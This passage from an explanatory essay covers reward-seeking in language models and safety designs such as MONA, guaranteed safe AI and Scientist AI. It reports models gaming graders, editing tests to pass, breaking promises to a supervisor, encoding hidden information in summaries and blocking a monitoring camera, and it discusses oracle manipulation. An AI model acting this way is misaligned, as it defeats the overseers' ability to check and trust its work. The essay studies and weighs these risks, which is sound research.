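If both copies lean towards the style that they believe the grader prefers, the language model favours the grader's preference over the user's. The documents need to name two opposed authorities because, when they described only one, the language models tended to infer that other authorities shared its preference, so pleasing the grader and pleasing the user again looked the same.

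Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three language models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other three authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

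A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The language model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
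|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise close to 87 per cent of the time. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The same difference between the early and late checkpoints appeared in a second task, where the language model had an incentive to falsify a report.

These results undermine step 2 for language models. A new belief about the grader was enough to make the late checkpoint keep this promise, even though no grader had rewarded it for doing so between the two measurements. A one-step Q-learner would have needed new rewards to change its behaviour. The checkpoint behaved like a planner that learns about a distant change and adapts at once, but a simple rule such as "do what the grader likes" would produce the same behaviour without predicting a sequence of events.

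The safeguard argument also fails for language models trained with PPO or GRPO, because neither algorithm has a step where designers could make the model score predicted futures with a reward function of their choice. If the model reasons about the grader at all, it predicts the reward that the grader will record, as the ordinary reward maximiser does in the gridworld. The model can therefore have some of a planner's ability to find exploits but lack the scoring step that would let designers remove the gain from tampering.

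Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two more language models in a setting that rewarded cheating. The models could pass coding problems by editing the tests, and they learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues measured how far beliefs about the grader shifted the models' coding style. On short Python problems, the average shift was 86 percentage points for the altered gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

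The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of language models, on mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the comparison on Olmo 3, an open language model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method can't easily distinguish these explanations in a language model they haven't studied before, because they had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results.

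### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking grows during training, one possible cause is that it works in many environments. Suppose a unit of training in one environment doubles the weight of any strategy that earns reward there. A local habit, such as always adding a certain comment to code, starts with 100 times the weight of the strategy "work out what the grader wants and do it". After ten units of training in a single environment, both have doubled ten times, so the habit still has 100 times the weight. If the ten units are instead spread over ten environments, each with its own local habit that starts at the same weight, each habit doubles only once. The general strategy doubles ten times, provided its gains in one environment carry over to the others, and ends up with about five times the weight of any one habit.

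*Physics of RL*, an essay with a more detailed toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in the training environments can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however rare it was at the start. The variety needed follows a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a general framework for such effects. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several language models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Developers vary their training environments to make language models generally capable,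 so they can't avoid this pressure just by training on fewer kinds of task.

### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

Designers can also limit which consequences the training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent on short horizons and letting an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however much later they arrive:

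ordinary credit for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA credit for step t = rₜ + approvalₜ

A person or another AI system gives the approval by rating how useful the action looks for the future. Rewards from later steps never count toward earlier ones.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program and then write code to pass them. Suppose its code passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary training rewards the tests for the later success of the code, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA rewards the tests only according to the overseer's rating. If the overseer rates thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1, training reinforces the thorough tests and still rewards the code separately for passing. In the experiment, ordinary training did lead to tests that were easy to pass, while MONA avoided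 this and produced better code.

In another experiment, a language model learned from biased decisions on loan applications, and it summarised each application before deciding on it. With ordinary training, it learned to word its summaries so that they contained hidden information it wasn't supposed to use. In the third experiment, set in a gridworld, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole while monitored by a camera. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in more. MONA prevented both strategies.

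This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick. Blocking a camera brings no immediate reward, and if the overseer sees no use in it, nothing reinforces it. An overseer who rated the action highly for a mistaken reason could still teach it to the agent. But the agent isn't rewarded for finding sequences of actions whose later reward depends on deceiving the overseer.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by flattering a user or editing the tests and the code together. Step length therefore matters a good deal for language models, which can write a long plan in one answer. Richens and colleagues proved that agents trained for immediate goals need not learn how their environment works, but a language model may already know. MONA doesn't remove that knowledge; it only avoids rewarding the agent for using it to increase later rewards.

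MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. At the start point, neither the stairs nor the corridor brings any immediate reward, so a MONA robot's choice would depend entirely on the overseer's rating. If the overseer believed the stairs were safe, the robot would keep taking them and falling on one trip in ten, because the falls would never lower its credit for choosing the stairs. The overseer could study the accident records and change the rating. But if the rating followed the outcome of each trip, training would again include the later rewards and the incentive to block the camera.

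## Whether an explicit model makes an agent easier to check

An overseer who rates an agent's actions, as MONA requires, has to work out what those actions will lead to. This should be easier if the agent makes predictions of its own and the overseer can look at them. The argument for giving agents an explicit world model runs roughly as follows:

1. A model-based agent keeps its predictions, its goal and its planner in separate parts.
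2. People can read, test and replace each part.
3. They can therefore check a plan before the agent carries it out, and change the goal without retraining the agent.

All of this is true of the robot that counts its trips. An engineer can open its record, find "charger 0.9, fall 0.1" under the landing, and compare those numbers with last month's accident reports. If the robot plans to climb, the engineer can see that the plan has a 10 per cent chance of causing a fall. If someone pads the floor, the engineer only has to change one number. Few larger agents have all of these features.

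### Planning costs more than remembering

Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that learned systems tend not to keep their world model, planner and reward function separate. Orthogonality is the idea that an intelligent system's goals are independent of its abilities. In a fully separated agent, one could swap any of the three parts without changing the others. But such an agent has to plan at every step, which takes too much computation to be practical. Engineers instead use training to compute the answers in advance and store them in a policy or a value function. The resulting agent is fast, but it may do badly if given a different reward.

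ID-WM, the two-level planner, needed about nine times as much computing time as the fastest policy in the same comparison. A trained Dreamer actor avoids this extra computation by acting without a search, but it therefore produces no plan to check. Engineers have to retrain it to give it a new goal, though they can do this inside the world model without collecting new experience. Wang and colleagues add that a policy trained this way can keep the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

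A planner that relies partly on stored values can also fail to respond to a change in its reward function. Suppose the robot looks one step ahead with a perfect model and then uses stored values, −1 for the landing and 6 for the hall. Someone pads the floor and changes the penalty in the reward function to 20. The robot's plan ends on the landing, before any fall, so its calculation doesn't include the new penalty. The robot stays in the corridor, although the stairs are now worth 7. MuZero also relies on learned values at the end of its search, so changing its reward would cause the same kind of problem.

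Some newer systems use the same parameters to predict the future and to choose actions. Wang and colleagues note that this may improve learning, but it makes predicting, evaluating and acting harder to separate. A single error can then corrupt both the plan and the check on it.

Millidge describes full separation as one end of a trade-off and expects different systems to settle at different points along it. The forum version of *Orthogonality is expensive* limits the claim to agents that can switch goals while running. The essay contains no measurements, and Millidge leaves open how steeply the required computation rises with separation. An agent that makes a few important decisions a day would probably have time to plan each one in full, but one that controls a motor a hundred times a second probably wouldn't.

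### Reading a model and testing it

A separate part can still be unreadable. Wang and colleagues compare several families of world model, and the differences between them matter a good deal to an inspector. For the robot's stairs, they would look something like this:

| Kind of model | What an inspector sees | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Table of counts | "Charger 0.9, fall 0.1" | Events that haven't happened yet |
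| Compressed state | A list of numbers | Whether the list records the hazard at all |
| Predicted video | A film of the robot crossing the landing | Wrong physics behind a realistic picture |
| Map of objects | The positions of the robot, the walls and a puddle | Anything the sensors missed |
| Rewards and values only | −1 | The fall |

An agent that plans with compressed states is not much easier to interpret than a policy network, because an inspector can tell which numbers are predictions but not what they represent. Predictions shown as video are easier to follow, but people may trust them too much. Even Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft, which people can play, contains errors.

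People can test a model they can't read if it also predicts something recognisable, such as an image or a cost. They can get its prediction for any state and compare it with what happens. With a policy, they can test only its actions. Predictions about rare accidents are slow to confirm, however, even when they are readable. A model gives an engineer a specific risk to check, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Ruling out a fall risk above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 climbs without a fall.

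Developers can sometimes check a model-free agent's plans too, since simple probes could read the Sokoban network's planned moves from its activations. For language-model agents, Upreti and colleagues suggest keeping the world model outside the network, as a record of how the tools work and what the task requires, so that developers can inspect it when the agent does badly. But the agent may not act on the record even if it is accurate, because a language model can act on a belief that it never writes down.

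### Two landings that look the same to the reward

Even a model that makes perfect predictions for its task may lack information that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency because two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

Suppose the building has two safe staircases. Each leads to its own landing, from which the robot always reaches the charger for a reward of 8. The robot has to push through a swing door to leave the south landing, and the door hits someone on the other side one time in ten. The north landing has no door. The reward is the same whether or not anyone is hit.

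| | North landing | South landing |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of hitting someone | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chance predicted from a merged state | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A value-equivalent model, like MuZero's, only has to predict rewards, values and good actions. These are the same for both landings, so training allows the model to give both the same hidden state, and doing so saves capacity. An inspector would then find only one landing in the model, although the building has two.

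Adding a safety rule later doesn't help the robot tell the two landings apart, because any cost function that reads the hidden state receives the same input for both and must return the same number. If the robot has used the staircases equally often, the best single estimate is 0.05 injuries per trip. The robot would then refuse both staircases under a limit of 0.02, including the harmless one, and accept both under a limit of 0.06, including the one that exceeds it.

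Engineers can train the model to predict injuries as well as rewards, as SafeDreamer does with its safety costs. This works for hazards that someone listed before training. To predict other hazards, the model must have kept information that had no use during training. Millidge's point about resources applies here too, because a fully flexible model has to store whatever might matter for some other goal. A model trained to predict whole camera images keeps more information than one trained to predict rewards, but if its capacity is limited, it may still lose small or rare details.

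### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build the readable model first and make the AI system answer to it. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
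- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the robot, the world model might estimate the risk of a fall on the landing at between 0 and 26 per cent, and the specification might allow at most 0.02 falls per trip. The verifier could prove that "take the corridor" meets the limit but not that "take the stairs" does, so the robot would not be allowed to climb. People only need to understand the model and the specification, so the network that proposed the route can be opaque.

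Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5 and rank a black-box simulator at only level 1. They also argue that a readable world model may be easier to get than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are easier to write down than a strong player's skill.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need very accurate data about starting conditions.

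Nora Ammann, who worked on the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be sound, not exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, even if it can't give the actual figure. The robot's range of 0 to 26 per cent is sound in the same way, since the true risk is 10. Ammann also proposes several defences against a model that turns out to be wrong:

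- A monitor compares what happens with what the model allowed, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ.
- The proof covers only a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down.
- The verifier checks only that the backup system could still recover over the next couple of steps, which is easier than proving that the main system is safe indefinitely.

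These defences work only if the warning comes early enough. In the earlier example of a car driving towards a cliff on a wet road, a monitor could detect the model's error only once the car was braking, and by then the car would be too close to the edge to stop.

A sound model can also be of little use, because if its ranges are very wide, it allows the agent to do almost nothing. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models would be tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter asks what a sound model of human psychology would look like, which is hard to answer for any AI system that talks to people. Ammann doesn't present the approach as a remedy for every risk, and points out that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. In this approach, those assumptions are at least written down, so people can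 audit them.

The largest attempt to build such systems has since changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a £59 million programme on the idea. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in physical and commercial settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. It later cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway.

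Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that £18 million was moved from that research to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme dropped a second round of physical applications and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The first round of physical projects continues, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

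ARIA gives urgency as the reason for this change, so the change isn't evidence that sound models of physical settings are impossible. But the demonstration the critics asked for will now come mainly from software, where their objection is weakest because a program's rules are already written down and a model of them can be close to exact. As AI systems take over the proving in Ammann's plan, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. Hatfield-Dodds also identified these as the remaining burden.

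### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that has no planner or goal and doesn't act. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an "inference machine" that answers questions with probabilities.

The theories are cause-and-effect statements in ordinary or formal language. The system keeps many of them and gives more weight to those that are shorter and that predicted the data better. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight. Suppose that after ten safe climbs the system considers two theories, one that the stairs never cause a fall and one that they cause a fall one time in ten. Ten safe climbs have a probability of 1 under the first theory and 0.35 under the second. If the two started with equal weight, the second now has 0.35/1.35, or 26 per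 cent, of the total. The system therefore predicts a 2.6 per cent risk of a fall on the next climb, whereas a robot that only counted past falls would estimate zero.

Bengio and colleagues want to use such predictions as a guardrail for other AI systems. The predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action would break at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. With a threshold of 2 per cent, it would block the climb. But if the theory of dangerous stairs took one more bit to write down, the estimate would be 1.5 per cent and the climb would go ahead. The result can therefore depend on the language the system uses to write its theories, and how to choose that language is an open question.

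The design has a readable part and an unreadable one, which Bengio and colleagues compare to the rules of Go and the large neural network needed to play it well. Their inference machine is a neural network trained partly on examples that the world model generates, and they expect many of its answers to be hard to interpret in full. It computes answers in advance for the reason Millidge gives, but the theories remain available, so a person can ask for the explanation behind an answer and question any step of it.

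A well-known objection to oracles, as systems that only answer questions are often called, is that people act on the answers. If a trusted predictor puts a bank's chance of failing at 90 per cent, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the forecast had been 1 per cent, the bank might have survived. When several forecasts would each prove correct if given, the predictor's forecast in effect determines what happens.

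Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer several replies:

- Training uses a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after an answer, and each consistent question has one correct probability.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- A second copy can judge whether it would be harmful to release an answer.

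In theory, these replies remove much of the incentive to manipulate people. But a trained network only approximates the correct probability, and its errors could still influence events. Asking about a world in which nobody sees the forecast also doesn't tell the depositors about their own situation, since they do see it.

A harder problem is that someone could turn the predictor into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out each answer. The combination would be a model-based agent with a very good model. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the predictor to screen such questions, but they acknowledge that technical measures aren't enough and also call for laws and international treaties.

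When the proposal was published in February 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI systems. The proposal's short-term plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. That would be quicker than building the full design, but such a model has learned to imitate people, which is one of the things the full design is meant to avoid.

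### Extracting a model from a trained agent

Overseers might not have to build a separate model if they could extract one from a capable model-free agent. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's choices between pairs of goals are enough to do this. An overseer could then run the agent's plan in the extracted model and look for accidents.

The method requires a finite environment with no irreversible steps, and an agent that is reliably good at the goals the overseer uses as questions, but not necessarily at others. Richens and colleagues tested the method in an environment with only 2,000 transition probabilities. A system described by twenty variables with four values each, and ten actions, has about 10²⁵ of them. Nobody could extract them all one at a time, so an overseer would have to ask about a few that matter. Many of the most important ones, such as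 the chance that a robot will fall and break, concern irreversible steps, which the method doesn't cover.

The method also assumes that the agent pursues the goal it receives. Richens and colleagues present their result as one of three related inferences. A model and a goal determine a good policy, a policy and a model reveal something about the goal, and a policy and a goal reveal the model. An overseer who doubts the agent's goal has only the policy and can't work out the goal or the model from it.

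The robot that beeps or flashes before pushing a door ten times shows how this could go wrong. If it knows that the door opens with probability 0.3 and wants only to succeed, it first switches to beeping when the limit is three openings. If it also slightly prefers beeping, it may switch when the limit is two. The overseer would then estimate the probability at 0.2, and couldn't tell from these choices whether the robot was wrong about the door or wanted something else. Overseers could catch this error by pushing the door themselves, but they would need the extracted model most for facts they can't easily check.

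Extraction may also conflict with other safeguards. If developers train an agent on short horizons, as in MONA, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so overseers may have no model to extract.
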